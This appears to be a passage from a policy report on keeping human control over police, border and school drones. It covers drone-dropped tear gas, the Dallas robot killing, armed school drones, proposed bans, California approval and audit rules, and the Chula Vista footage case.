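| Do they have time? | Often not, with so many jobs unfilled | Depends on the boat and the nearest ship | Usually, before a planned flight |
| Can they stop or reverse it? | They can end a search, but can't undo a late rescue | Not once Libya has the position | They can end the flight, but not take back copied video |
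| Who answers for it? | CBP, which doesn't formally investigate missed detections | Frontex and Libya can each point to the other | CBP for the flight and ICE for the arrests, with nobody clearly answering for both |

In the two chains that cross between agencies, people lose most of their control at the moment of sharing, because afterward they can complain but can no longer refuse or ask questions.

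### Closing the gaps

An agency that lends a drone should therefore set its conditions before takeoff. The borrower should state in writing what the flight is for, who will see the video, when they will delete it, and whether they may share it or run face recognition on it. The lender needs a named person who can refuse the request and cut the feed if the purpose changes. In Los Angeles, a written purpose of "officer safety" would have justified sending live video to officers on the street, but not posting a clip as part of a political dispute with state politicians. City departments need the same terms when a federal agency asks for their drone video. They also need software that shows who is watching. San Francisco had no such software when outsiders found the link to its live video.

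An outright ban on telling Libya about boats could leave people to drown when no other ship is near. Frontex could instead simultaneously alert every vessel able to help, including charities' ships. If several can reach the boat, it should ask one that will take the passengers somewhere safe. The decision is hard when a boat is overloaded but still moving, because waiting for a better rescuer risks the passengers' lives. A duty officer should make that decision and record which ships were in range, so that an investigator can later judge whether Libya was the only choice.

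The agency that finds someone in danger should have to learn what happened to them. It could keep each case open until staff record an outcome, such as a rescue, an arrest, a return to another country or a death. If the organization it alerts won't report back, the agency should treat that as a reason not to share information with it again. Frontex would have to record where the passengers landed, and CBP would have to record whether anyone searched for the person its tower found.

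An open case can't help people whom no tower flagged, because no case was opened for them. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Investigation Finds Migrant Deaths Near Border Surveillance Towers* (2026) lists a comprehensive audit of deaths near the towers among the reporters' recommendations. The reporters' sources said CBP could have carried one out since at least 2015 but never had. Such an audit would start from each body and work back through the tower's recordings and alerts.

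Border Patrol responded to 3,302 rescue events in fiscal 2024, according to GAO. CBP already has to report to Congress every year on its efforts to prevent migrant deaths, but its 2025 report left out some of the required information about rescue beacons, which people in trouble can use to call for help. A Border Patrol official told GAO that the agency had omitted part of this information by accident and had not known that it had to report the rest. Border Patrol's procedures named the manager who had to write the report but did not list what the law required it to include. A duty to follow up detections would need to be in the instructions that staff on shift use, with the name of the person responsible beside each open case.

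## Using force from a drone

Some police forces have used drones and robots as weapons. A person picks the target on a screen and triggers the weapon in remotely piloted force, while an autonomous weapon system does both in machine-selected force.

Police have dropped tear gas on crowds from remotely piloted drones, and in Dallas they killed a man with a remotely controlled robot carrying explosives. No documented police case involves a drone that selected a person and used force by itself, so a ban on autonomous weapons would not have prevented any of the known cases.

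### Dallas, Gaza and India

On July 8, 2016, Dallas police killed Micah Johnson, a gunman who had just shot five officers dead. They sent a bomb-disposal robot carrying explosives toward him and detonated the explosives. According to *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’* (Har and Lauer, 2022), this was the first time police had killed a suspect with a robot. The ACLU later described it as the only time American police had done so.

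People controlled every step in Dallas, and they had more time than an officer in a gunfight. That time makes the killing harder to justify in one respect. By Heyns's standard, deadly force requires an imminent threat, and police who have time to rig a bomb may also have time to try something else. But a cornered gunman who has already killed five officers may shoot the next one who comes near. More human control gave the police a better chance of deciding correctly, but it doesn't show that they did.

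Two years later, Israeli border police used drones against crowds. AFP's *Israeli drone drops tear gas on Gaza protesters* (2018) describes a drone releasing about ten gas canisters from a height of 10 to 20 meters over a protest on March 30, 2018. The falling canisters injured several people. A police spokesman said the aim was to keep protesters out of certain areas.

A canister dropped from that height falls for 1.4 to 2 seconds and lands at roughly 30 to 45 mph. Someone running can cover more than five meters in that time. The operator can therefore choose a patch of ground to aim at, but not whom the canister hits.

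Operators sometimes dropped gas in places that were indefensible. *The Gaza Strip and Israel*, by the International Network of Civil Liberties Organizations (INCLO) and Physicians for Human Rights, collects cases. A foreign correspondent saw a drone drop gas about 500 meters beyond the border, above a tent of women and children who were not protesting. A UN commission found that a drone had dropped gas onto a clearly marked field hospital. In 2022 Israeli police began using the same weapon inside Israel, against Bedouin citizens protesting in the Negev, and then against worshipers at the al-Aqsa mosque compound in Jerusalem during riots there.

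On February 13, 2024, security forces in the Indian state of Haryana used a drone to drop tear gas on farmers marching toward Delhi. The farmers said that several canisters hit them well inside the neighboring state of Punjab, which would mean that one state's police had used force in another without an officer crossing the border. Rediff (2024) reported that a Punjab official then wrote to his Haryana counterpart asking him to keep the drone out of Punjab.

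### American laws and products

In the United States, armed police drones have mostly remained proposals and demonstrations. *Armed Drones and Ethical Policing* (Enemark, 2021) provides a useful history and weighs the ethical arguments. Enemark wrote that there had been no reports of police anywhere using armed drones violently, although the Gaza case had occurred three years earlier.

Customs and Border Protection was reportedly interested as early as 2010 in fitting its drones with weapons to immobilize people. In 2014 the company Chaotic Moon demonstrated a drone with an electric-shock weapon on an intern who had volunteered. In 2015 North Dakota became the first state to pass a law allowing police drones to carry weapons described as nonlethal. A 2017 Connecticut bill would have let police arm drones with deadly weapons in limited circumstances, but it failed in committee.

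Taser International, now called Axon, discussed an electric-shock drone with police chiefs in 2016. A spokesman said customers had begun asking about one after the Dallas killing. In 2022 Axon proposed such drones as a way to stop school shootings. Members of its ethics board resigned as a group, worried that the drones would shock innocent students or that hackers would abuse them, and Axon halted development. As of 2026, another company is putting armed drones into schools.

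### School drones flown from Austin

Campus Guardian Angel, a company in Austin, Texas, that press reports also call Mithril Defense, keeps small drones in armored boxes in school hallways. Teachers can raise an alarm with an app or a panic button, and company pilots in Austin then fly the drones toward the attacker.

The drones have flashing lights and sirens, and can spray pepper gel or ram a person at up to 60 mph. Some reports describe pepper balls or powder-filled bullets instead of gel, so a school should ask which weapon it is getting. The Colorado Sun (2026) reports that the company aims to launch a drone within five seconds, reach the attacker within 15 seconds and stop the attack within a minute.

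The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters* reported in July 2026 that at least nine schools were due to test the system in the 2026–27 school year: three in Florida, five in Georgia and one in Colorado. Georgia had not yet finalized its schools. Deltona High School in Florida, with about 1,700 students, was the first to install the drones and planned to have 39. Florida paid $557,000 for its first pilot and has approved another $564,000, while the Colorado school is paying for its own.

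The drones had never confronted a real school shooter, according to reports published through August 2026. The evidence for them comes from drills and demonstrations that the company led. The Texas Tribune's *Photos* (2026) reports 25 demonstrations. In one at a Texas high school during the winter break, drones flew at up to 50 mph indoors, searched rooms and confronted an actor playing the shooter. In others, they knocked over dummies.

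These exercises show that skilled pilots can fly fast through a building and hit a target, but not how often they would hit the right person in a crowded hallway. *Drones to Stop School Shootings* (Blad, 2026) reports that closed doors also stop the drones. The drones can break some windows, but someone has to open doors for them, and teachers are supposed to keep doors closed during a lockdown.

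Florida plans to count violent incidents, measure response times and ask people whether they feel safer. These measures are unlikely to show whether the drones stop shootings. Blad reports 13 school shootings that caused injury or death in the first five months or so of 2026. If there are 30 a year among roughly 100,000 American public schools, a shooting would occur at one of nine average schools about once every 370 years. Even if these nine schools were ten times as likely as average to have a shooting, one would occur about every 37 years.

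The states will learn much sooner how the system handles false alarms. The company told The Colorado Sun that it relies heavily on school police officers and local police to check whether a threat is real. Its staff also listen to the teacher who raised the alarm, and treat frantic screaming as a strong sign that the threat is real. But a teacher may also scream after mistaking a dropped tray for gunfire, or whisper while hiding from a real gunman.

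Georgia plans to test the drones both in schools with a police officer and in schools without one. A legislator who supports the program thinks schools without officers might benefit most, but nobody on site at those schools can do the check the company relies on. Before joining the pilot, such a school should find out who will confirm an alarm and how that person can do it within the five seconds the company allows for launching.

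### One second in a corridor

If a drone turns into a school corridor and its pilot sees someone 20 meters away, the drone will reach that person in about 1.5 seconds at 30 mph, or about 0.9 seconds at 50 mph.

The pilot can't use all of that time to look, because the video takes time to reach Austin, the pilot takes time to react, and the command takes time to travel back. If the two transmission delays add up to 0.2 seconds and the reaction takes half a second, the pilot can't respond to anything new that appears in the last 0.7 seconds before impact.

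The picture is also poor at that distance. If the camera has a 120-degree view and an image 1,280 pixels wide, a phone or small handgun about 15 centimeters long takes up only a few pixels until the drone is close. The table shows the conditions the pilot faces at three speeds.

| Speed | Time to cover 20 meters | Time to look before it is too late to break off | Size of a phone or handgun at that moment |
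|---|---|---|---|
| 50 mph | 0.9 seconds | 0.2 seconds | 6 pixels |
| 30 mph | 1.5 seconds | 0.8 seconds | 10 pixels |
| 15 mph | 3.0 seconds | 2.3 seconds | 20 pixels |

The delays and the camera are assumptions, and the company's equipment may be better. But even a camera with twice the resolution would show the phone as only 12 pixels wide at 50 mph.

In 0.2 seconds a pilot could probably tell that someone is standing in the corridor, and perhaps that they are wearing something dark. The pilot might notice a rifle held across the body, which would take up about 30 pixels. Six pixels would not be enough to tell a handgun from a phone. At 30 mph the pilot could see which way the person is moving, but a fleeing student and an attacker may both be running.

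Even in a perfect picture, a plainclothes officer with a gun can look just like the attacker, and so can a teacher who has just wrestled the gun away. Curtis Lavarello, a school security consultant, warned that pilots might mistake a fleeing student or a police officer for the shooter. To tell these people apart, the pilot needs to know what happened before the drone entered the corridor.

The company partly addresses this by building a three-dimensional model of each school and overlaying live pictures from the school's cameras, so its staff may be able to follow an attacker before the drone arrives. Teachers can also describe the attacker through the app. This could work well in a school with many cameras and one attacker in distinctive clothes, but it would work less well if several teachers pressed their buttons at once from different places. Michael Dorn, another security consultant,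 told Blad that this often happens in emergencies.

The drone also doesn't need to fly that fast to arrive on time. If it launches within five seconds, it has ten seconds left to meet the company's target, enough to cover 67 meters at an average of 15 mph. With 39 drones in one building, one may well start that close. A pilot could approach at 15 mph, have more than two seconds to look, and speed up only after identifying the attacker. The company's chief executive, Justin Marston, says most of the shooting happens in a two-minute period, and three more seconds would be a small part of that time. Someone could still be killed during the delay, but lives could also be lost if the drone rammed the officer who was about to stop the attack.

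### What the weapons can do to a person

A mistake could also do more harm than "nonlethal" suggests. At 60 mph, one of the 2.5-pound drones carries about three and a half times the energy of a baseball pitched at 90 mph, though some of that energy would go into breaking the drone. Marston told The Colorado Sun that a person it hit would "probably" survive, in extreme pain. He was speaking of an attacker, but a drone that hit a 14-year-old by mistake would strike with the same force.

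The UN human rights office's guidance on less-lethal weapons, *LLW Guidance* (2020), advises against using chemical irritants in closed spaces that lack adequate ventilation or an exit, because people could suffocate. A classroom in lockdown may be such a space. Gel spreads through the air less than a fine spray, so it is a better choice indoors, but a school should still see test results for its own rooms.

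The guidance also calls for testing independent of the manufacturer, covering all reasonably likely uses and people who may be especially vulnerable. For a school, that includes children with asthma and children short enough that a drone aimed at an adult's chest would hit them in the face. Demonstrations with dummies don't meet this standard. A better test would put role-players in a corridor, some playing armed officers and some holding phones, and have an outside evaluator record whom the pilots hit.

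Force is easy to justify if the pilot identifies the right person, because police may lawfully shoot someone who is killing children, and ramming or gel is less dangerous than a bullet. The objections to school drones are about identification, bystanders and whether the drones work, and they would be weaker if independent drills went well. Marston also said the drones could respond if a student pulled a knife during a fight. That goes beyond stopping a shooter, and a school that agrees to drones only for shootings should write that limit into the contract.

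### Sending a weapon instead of an officer

Enemark gives two main arguments for arming police drones. One is that governments have a duty to protect officers as well as the public, so they should avoid sending a person into danger if a drone can do the job. The other is that a safe officer may use less force. In Northern Ireland, the use of force fell drastically after police received full-length shields and fireproof overalls. A remote pilot is even safer, and so can wait before using force.

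A drone can also reach a scene faster than an officer who has to drive there. In Enemark's most favorable example, a lone sniper in a tall building is firing on a crowd, nobody else is near the sniper, and a drone can get there first. Force is plainly necessary and the risk to bystanders is low. The drone can also warn the sniper over a loudspeaker before it fires.

The pilot's patience doesn't help when someone else is in immediate danger, and the pilot has a worse view than an officer on the scene would. Enemark thinks the officer can better judge a hostage-taker's demeanor, negotiate, and accept a surrender at once. If a school attacker drops the gun and raises both hands, the pilot has to notice within a second or so and call off the drone.

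A drone also has fewer ways than an officer to use mild force. When officers use force, they most often use their hands, for instance to push someone or hold an arm. A drone can't do that, so its mildest physical force may be pepper spray or an electric shock. Enemark worries that police would use the force they have available instead of the force they should use. A department can reduce this risk by sending officers along with the drone, but doing so gives up much of the safety that was the reason for arming the drone.

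It is harder to show that armed drones make police use force more readily, because few police forces have used them and nobody has published a comparison, but the tear gas cases give some support. In Gaza, and in India according to the farmers, drones dropped gas far beyond the police lines on people whom officers on foot could not have reached or had no authority to reach. Without the drones, at least some of those people would probably not have been gassed.

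Enemark suggests that protesters may become angrier if they can't reach or even see the officers using a drone against them, and that gas released from above could start a stampede. The UN guidance allows police to use tear gas on violent groups if people are first warned and given time and a safe route to leave. It adds that gas landing behind a violent group may drive the group toward the police. A drone makes that mistake easier because it can fly over the crowd and release gas on any side.

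In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), the US Supreme Court said that courts must judge police force from the perspective of "a reasonable officer on the scene." Enemark notes that on a strict reading, a remote officer could never use this defense. That reading is probably too strict, because the Court was contrasting the officer's view at the time with hindsight. Courts would more likely expect greater care from a remote pilot. The Court made allowance for officers forced into split-second decisions, and a pilot safe in an office has less claim to that allowance unless someone else is in immediate danger.

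### Is a remote pilot enough?

The UN guidance says the nature of policing places "special constraints" on using force remotely, because distance reduces the chance to assess a situation and resolve it without violence. It calls for "an appropriate measure of human control" and says governments should authorize remote or autonomous weapons only if they can ensure lawful use. Enemark criticizes the guidance for not explaining how police could ensure lawful use of an armed drone.

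The five control questions help fill the gap. A pilot who chooses every target clearly satisfies the first, because the pilot can refuse to fire. The answers to the others depend on the weapon and the setting. In Dallas, the police knew whom they were targeting and had time to decide. An operator dropping tear gas may also have time, but can't control which people breathe it. If ten people in a crowd are throwing stones and two hundred are not, the gas from a single canister affects them all. With such a weapon, even the most attentive operator can't follow Heyns's rule that police must assess force separately for each person.

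A school drone pilot can choose one person, but at 50 mph has 0.2 seconds to choose and can't turn the drone back in the last 16 meters. A school should know whether the drone will stop or continue into whoever is there if the connection fails in those meters. At that speed, the pilot resembles a soldier who presses a button when a light goes on. A pilot who slows down, watches the building's cameras and hears from an officer inside can have real control of the same drone.

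The school system's four steps (launch, lights and sirens, gel, ramming) offer a practical way to decide how much proof a pilot needs before acting. Launching a drone by mistake or flashing lights at the wrong person does little harm, so a credible alarm should be enough for the first two steps. Before using gel or ramming, the pilot should have seen a weapon or an attack, and a colleague watching the school's cameras should independently agree that the target is the person the pilot saw. If they disagree, the pilot can keep using lights and sirens.

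Responsibility is less clear in a school than in a police department. A teacher raises the alarm, a company pilot in another state uses the force, and a sheriff or school board may have approved the contract. Under the UN guidance, private security firms should also report any death or injury promptly, and governments should regulate them. Company pilots also need the protection that UN rules give police officers who refuse an unlawful order, because their employer's business depends on showing successful uses of the drones.

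Software may also take over from the remote pilots of drones that use force. Campus Guardian Angel had five pilots in May 2026, mostly recruited for their skill in drone racing, and hopes to serve thousands of schools. If a hoax set off alarms at a dozen schools at once, there would be more schools to cover than pilots. The company could hire more people, or it could let software fly the final approach and eventually select the target. Published accounts don't mention any plan to use software this way. But the commercial argument for leaving a decision to software gets stronger as the time to make it gets shorter. A contract should therefore require a human pilot to select each target, and require new approval before that changes.

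### Bans and their gaps

In March 2021, two New York City council members introduced a bill that would have barred the city's police from arming robots and from using unarmed robots in ways substantially likely to kill. Human Rights Watch's *Don’t Arm Robots in Policing* (2021) recommended the bill as a model. It was only fifteen lines long, according to Wood's *A New York City Councilmember has proposed the first bill*.

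In late 2022, San Francisco's supervisors approved a policy that let police use robots to kill in some circumstances, then reversed themselves within days, in December, after public protest. Guariglia (2026), in *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones*, written for EFF, calls San Francisco the first city to change its policy to ban deadly force by police robots. According to the same article, the New York bill had not become law.

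A Massachusetts bill, filed in 2023 by Senator Michael Moore and Representative Lindsay Sabadosa, was broader. Gizmodo's *Massachusetts Wants to Ban Gun-Wielding Robots* says the bill would have banned making, selling or using robots with mounted weapons, and using robots to threaten or restrain people. According to the ACLU of Massachusetts, it would also have required police to get a warrant before sending a robot onto private property, except in an emergency, and made records of robot use public.

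| Measure | What it restricts or allows | Who must follow it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Dakota, 2015 | Allows weapons described as nonlethal on drones | Police | Law |
| New York City, 2021 | Any weapon on a robot, or a use likely to kill | City police | Not passed |
| San Francisco, 2022 | Deadly force by robot | City police | Adopted |
| Massachusetts, 2023 | Mounted weapons, threats and restraint | Everyone, with exceptions | Apparently not passed |
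| California, 2024 | Weapons on robots | Makers and users | Vetoed by the governor |
| New York State | Weapons on robots | Civilians, with police exempt | Apparently not passed |

The two entries marked "apparently" are based on Guariglia's *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* (2026), published on November 30. Guariglia writes that Americans are realizing no laws protect them from armed police drones and robots. That is too sweeping, since Enemark reports that several states had expressly banned weapons on drones by 2015. But Guariglia probably would not have written it if Massachusetts or New York had recently passed one of these bills. A council that wants to copy either bill should check its current status with the legislature.

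The wording of these measures matters because each could miss a case that has already happened or may happen soon. San Francisco's ban covers deadly force, but the tear gas, pepper gel and electric-shock weapons that people have put on drones are all meant to be less lethal. EFF wants a ban to cover all bodily harm, including harm from pepper spray, rubber bullets and ramming.

EFF also wants laws to name both drones and robots. Descriptions of the machine used in Dallas show why this is needed. Enemark treats it as a land-based robot, while the article *Theorizing the advent of weaponized drones as techniques of domestic paramilitary policing* calls it a killer drone. A defense lawyer could exploit the same ambiguity.

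A law that binds only the police would not cover the school drones, because a private company's employees fly them. A law that applied to everyone, like the bill in Massachusetts, would cover them. But that bill made exceptions for defense contractors and police bomb squads, according to Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots*. The Dallas police killed Johnson with a bomb-squad robot, so lawmakers should limit any exception for bomb squads to making explosives safe.

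EFF also says that cities should not buy armed drones and should bar the use of multi-purpose drones to cause harm. Both rules are necessary. The Dallas police improvised their weapon, so a ban on buying weapons would not have stopped them. If cities banned only the use, armed drones would remain in storage for the next emergency.

A complete ban would rule out using force from a drone even against Enemark's lone sniper. A city might accept this because such cases are rare and because a weapon bought for a sniper would also be available for a protest. If it wants an exception, it could allow force only against a person who is actively trying to kill others, with a named commander approving each use. The case for banning drone-dropped tear gas is stronger, because operators cannot aim it at one person, whatever their training or approval procedure.

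### Promises from Skydio and Axon

Where no law applies, police departments and the companies that supply them largely decide whether to arm police drones. The International Association of Chiefs of Police says police drones should carry no weapons. Enemark points out that the association based this position on likely public opposition, so the association could drop it if opinion changed.

Skydio has already changed its position on the military. When a podcast interviewer asked Adam Bry in June 2026 about the belief that Skydio would stop armed forces from putting weapons on its drones, he said he had "gotten some things wrong" and called it misguided for people in a Silicon Valley office to ban particular uses. EFF concludes that Skydio will not restrict what its customers do with its drones. This conclusion goes further than Bry's answer, since the question was about armed forces, but his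 reason, that engineers shouldn't overrule the people who use the technology, would apply equally to police.

In November 2026 Axon announced that it would invest $1.2 billion in Skydio and become its only distributor to public safety agencies in the United States and Canada (SecurityInfoWatch, *Axon to Invest $1.2B in Skydio, Gain Exclusive Public Safety Distribution Rights*, 2026). The companies expected to complete the deal in stages in late 2026 and early 2027. They had considered a full takeover, but Skydio will stay independent and Axon will hold a non-voting minority stake (Page, *Axon invests $1.2B in Skydio after companies reject acquisition*, 2026).

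Once the deal takes effect, Axon, which makes Taser weapons and once planned to mount them on drones, will be the only seller of Skydio's drones to American police. The deal covers drones used as first responders and doesn't arm them. Axon can't vote on what Skydio builds, but Skydio will depend on Axon to reach its police customers, which gives Axon influence that a non-voting shareholder would not normally have.

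A department that wants unarmed drones shouldn't rely on either company's current policy. Its purchase contract can bar the vendor from supplying weapons or weapon mounts, or enabling software that aims or releases weapons, unless the city council approves it in a public vote. That term should also bind any later owner or distributor. Because police can improvise a weapon from ordinary equipment, the department's own rules need to forbid officers from attaching anything meant to hurt someone.

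## Approving a program and auditing it

A city can most easily get limits on a drone program, such as a ban on weapons, before it signs the contract. Afterward, it has paid, officers have started to rely on the drones, and the vendor has little reason to accept new limits. An elected council's most important work therefore comes before the first flight, but once the program is running, it needs a way to check whether the police and the vendor are following the terms it approved.

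### Notice and a policy before the purchase

California law requires this order. Assembly Bill 481 (AB 481), passed in 2021, requires local police to get approval for fifteen categories of "military equipment," the first of which includes remotely piloted aircraft. A department must post a proposed use policy online at least 30 days before a public hearing, according to the California Department of Justice's *Guidance for Preparing Assembly Bill 481 “Military Equipment” Use Policies* (2024). The policy lists the models, their number and cost, their permitted uses, the required training, and who will oversee compliance. The elected body then votes in open session, after public comment. The department needs this approval before it seeks a grant, accepts a donation, borrows equipment or asks companies for proposals.

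The council may approve the policy only if it finds that no reasonable alternative would keep officers and the public as safe. It must also find that the policy protects people's rights and welfare, that any purchase is reasonably cost-effective, and that the police have followed earlier policies or corrected their violations. The finding about alternatives deserves the most debate. For many calls, a patrol car or a second phone conversation with the caller is an alternative, and the department should have to say when neither would be enough.

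Each year the department reports on uses, costs, complaints and violations, and holds a community meeting. The council then votes on whether to renew. If equipment has not met the law's standards, the council must either refuse renewal or require changes to the policy. A lenient council could change the policy by loosening the rule that the police broke.

The law is weaker in practice than it looks. *AB 481 Requirements and Implementation Regarding Military Equipment* (2025), a memo to local governments from the ACLU of Northern California and American Friends Service Committee, reports that some councils have approved policies without comment and some departments have held no community meetings. The law requires a policy to describe enforceable sanctions only "if applicable," so a policy with no sanctions can still comply. The law also doesn't define "use," and according to the memo, Los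 Angeles police leave the mere "deployment" of military weapons out of their reports, while Long Beach police count deployments and uses separately. A council can prevent this problem with drones by defining every takeoff as a use.

Software updates create a larger gap. California's *Government Code* defines a "type" of equipment as items with the same manufacturer model number. A drone that gains license plate reading through an update keeps its model number, so the council may never hear about the change. However, police also need new approval to use existing equipment for a different purpose or in a different manner. A council can close the gap by stating in the policy that each automated feature is a separate manner of use.

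Cities can add their own laws. Berkeley regulates drones under two ordinances, one for surveillance technology and one for police equipment. Hearings that used to be routine have become heated in Berkeley, San Francisco, Santa Ana and Stockton, according to CalMatters' *Californians revolt against police drones after rapid adoption across state* (2026).

### Berkeley's review

Berkeley police wanted to add drones to the city's contract with Flock, at up to $750,000 for three years, according to the annotated agenda of the Berkeley City Council (2026). The resolution also covered fixed cameras, investigative software and a renewal of the city's plate readers. The Berkeley High Jacket, a student newspaper, reported an expansion of three drones and 16 cameras.

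The city's Police Accountability Board asked a UC Berkeley law center to review the plan. Maftah, who presented the review, found that parts of the draft policy were better than other cities' policies. Police would delete footage after 60 days unless it was evidence, and would publish information about each flight within 14 days. But the policy had no measures of success, no ban on recording sound, and no check on whether flights were mainly over certain neighborhoods. It didn't restrict what Flock or federal agencies could do with the data.

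The costs police disclosed were also incomplete, because they left out mobile data, evidence storage and replacement aircraft. Police listed about $231,500 for equipment, training and the first year's lease, and $277,000 a year for the continuing lease and radar. The total is about $785,000 over three years if the higher charge starts in the second year. Three of the four drone models in the plan had also just been added to a federal list of restricted foreign equipment, so the city might have had to replace them early.

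If the council didn't reject the plan outright, Maftah wanted an independent risk assessment, then a 12-month trial limited to violent crime, fires, and search and rescue. The council would set the conditions for success by ordinance before the trial began.

Police had answered some of these points the day before the board heard the review. *Follow up meeting with Arlo Malmberg and Lieutenant Christoper L. Bonaventure* (Wells, 2026), a board member's memo, lists the measures they proposed, including the time from dispatch to launch, the share of calls closed without an officer, and the time taken to find a person or car. The memo gives no target for any of them, and none of them counts mistakes. A program that worked quickly could score well on all of them even if it sent officers after the wrong person every week.

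The memo also reports that the vendor would give a discount if Berkeley's council approved the plan in March. The council did not meet that deadline, but such offers pressure councils to vote before their questions are answered.

The Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026) took no action on the night it heard the review. The council decided on May 7, after 156 people had spoken. In an 8-1 vote, it adopted amended drone policies but declined to sign the full agreement with Flock. One amendment allows drones at mass gatherings only in response to violent crime, when there is probable cause of a felony and an active threat of serious injury. The council voted 5 to 4 to seek competing bids and extend the plate-reader contract for a year. It also asked city staff to quantify the need for drones.

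This order of events gave the council more control than the original plan would have, because vendors now have to bid under rules that already exist. But the council's published summary of its decisions lists no numerical target for the drones. By the end of June, police were asking to invite bids on a package that included drones and was worth up to $2.4 million, according to The Berkeley Scanner's *Berkeley police hope to seek bids soon for drones, cameras* (2026). The council would still have to vote on the contract itself, and could add targets then.

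### Terms that decide whether control is real

A use policy binds the police. Some limits also have to go into the contract, because the vendor controls the software.

| Term | What to fix in writing | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Automated features | A list of every feature, each marked on or off | "Autonomous" can refer to any of five decisions |
| Changes after an update | New features arrive switched off, and one named city employee may turn on those the council has approved | An update can add a power without changing the aircraft |
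| Retention | A deletion date, with holds for complaints, records requests and audits | Footage may disappear before anyone asks for it |
| Outside access | Every agency, company and live link that can reach the video, with an end date for each | San Francisco's leaked link was set to last a year |
| Logs | Who decided, when, what they saw, and what the software had proposed | A flight path shows none of this |

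The named employee shouldn't supervise the drone desk, because a supervisor with a long queue of calls has a reason to switch on automatic launching. After each update, the vendor should send the department a list of every changed setting so the department knows what to retest.

Deleting footage early protects the people in it but destroys evidence of what police did. Under Berkeley's draft, a resident might first learn of a flight on day 14 and would have 46 days left to complain. A records request wouldn't extend that time. In January 2026 California's Supreme Court held that the state's public records law does not require agencies to preserve records while a request is pending, as Law360's *Takeaways From California High Court’s Public Records Decision* (2026) explains. Other laws may require them to, but a city can avoid the dispute by promising to keep any video that someone has complained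 about or requested.

Berkeley's draft contract said that the city owned its data, but ownership doesn't settle who can see it. Maftah notes that Oakland police granted federally marked requests for access through Flock's system in 2025, although California law barred them from sharing data with federal agencies. Berkeley's council asked for a term requiring a vendor to tell the city, as far as the law allows, about any request it receives for the city's data, including a subpoena.

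Officers themselves can also misuse surveillance tools. California lawmakers say that officers in seven counties used plate readers to stalk or harass people, according to CalMatters' *California kills bill regulating Flock cameras even as public rage grows*. A log of video searches should therefore record the officer's own login and a case number, and someone outside the unit should check that the case exists.

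Contract terms also need a penalty for violations. Berkeley's council told its negotiators to explore a penalty of $290,000 per violation in the plate-reader extension, a contract worth at most $200,000. A vendor may refuse that or raise its price. A smaller penalty combined with a right to cancel might be easier to get and would still penalize the vendor.

### A trial that can fail

The LAPD says its drone trial was meant to assess feasibility, and it lists goals such as shorter response times and greater officer safety. It says the program achieved its objectives, but the list contains no numbers, so it is hard to see what result would have counted as failure.

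A council should decide what would count as failure before anyone sees the trial's results. It could decide, for example, to end the program unless drones arrive at least three minutes before patrol officers on half of eligible calls and pilots catch nine in ten of the errors that auditors plant. The exact figures matter less than setting them in advance. The trial should also end by default on a set date, so that the police need a vote to continue it.

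Vague policy wording makes a program hard to audit. San Francisco's amended draft would allow drones for "public safety," Solinsky Duryea reports, a purpose so broad that an auditor could hardly ever find a flight that violated it.

### What a flight portal shows

Many cities publish records of their drone flights online. Chula Vista's portal gives the date, time, location, path and a summary of the call, and residents can ask why a drone flew over their house. The department answers from a short report it keeps on each flight. One from March 2021 records that an elderly man had fallen and that the drone arrived before police units, but that firefighters were already helping him. Los Angeles has a dashboard of flights and call types.

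With a year of entries from these portals, a resident or reporter can see which streets get the most flights and whether drones went to protests. But a flight path on a map doesn't show where the camera pointed, whom the pilot followed, or what the pilot told officers. The portals also omit launches that a pilot refused and whether a person or software chose the call. A city could publish several of these facts without endangering anyone's privacy. It could start by adding one column for who or what started the flight and another for whether the drone followed someone away from the scene.

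### The Chula Vista footage case

The obvious way to fill the gaps is to watch the drone footage. In April 2021 Arturo Castañares, publisher of the newspaper La Prensa San Diego, asked Chula Vista for all its drone footage from the previous month, except any from ongoing investigations. The city refused. It argued that all the footage was exempt as records of investigations, because every flight responds to a 911 call and every 911 call might involve a crime.

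The California Court of Appeal's *Arturo Castañares v. The Superior Court of San Diego County* (2023) rejected the blanket refusal to release drone footage and sorted the footage into three categories. Video in an investigative file is exempt. Video of police checking whether someone broke the law is also exempt, even if no file followed. The third category is video of factual inquiries, such as a drone sent to look for a mountain lion or a stranded driver. The investigation exemption doesn't cover that video, but a city may still withhold it by showing that the public interest in secrecy clearly outweighs the interest in disclosure. The city has to sort its footage call by call, but it can use its logs instead of watching every video.

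According to La Prensa San Diego's *CV Ordered to Pay $500K to LPSD Lawyers in Drone Case*, the winning side's account, the city put 298 videos in the first category, 57 in the second and 7 in the third. A judge watched the 37 that Castañares disputed and ordered the city to release 25. The state Supreme Court declined to review the order in August 2025, and another judge awarded Castañares's lawyer $499,114. The city had spent about $400,000 on its own defense by the end of 2023.

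The City of Chula Vista's *Statement on the Matter of Arturo Castañares* (2025) argued that the city had resisted releasing the video to protect residents. The city estimated that one employee would need 229 workdays to blur the faces, license plates and backyards in the full month of video Castañares had requested. At that rate, 25 videos of average length would take about 16 workdays. But the privacy concern is real, because once the city releases something to one person, it must release it to everyone who asks.

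The case established that police in California can't withhold footage merely because it came from a drone. But it didn't give the public a way to audit the program, because 337 of the 362 videos stayed secret. One of the released videos shows an unsuccessful search for a burning car. Footage from flights on which police suspected someone remains exempt, and a pilot is most likely to follow the wrong person on those flights.

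The ruling may also make automation riskier for police. California's Supreme Court had earlier held that bulk plate-reader scans are not records of investigations, because nobody aims them at a particular crime. The Court of Appeal distinguished Chula Vista's drones partly because an officer had used discretion in sending each one. If software launches the drone, or the drone reads every plate on the way, a requester has a better argument that the footage is bulk collection, though no court in the case had to decide that question.

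### Measures for the five questions

Since the public can't watch most of the video, a city needs an auditor who can. The auditor should report to the council or an oversight board and have direct access to the video and logs, so that the drone unit doesn't choose what the auditor sees.

| Control question | What to measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Can a person refuse this step? | Share of proposed launches that pilots refuse | Nobody refuses, or supervisors overrule most refusals |
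| Do they know enough? | Automated matches rejected; planted errors caught | Reviewers approve errors that the auditor planted |
| Do they have time? | Seconds from opening an alert to approving it | Approvals quicker than anyone could read the alert |
| Can they stop or reverse it? | Seconds to recall a drone in a drill; corrections that officers acknowledge | Officers act on alerts that the desk has withdrawn |
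| Who answers for it? | Share of logged decisions with one person's name | Shared logins, or "system" as the decision-maker |

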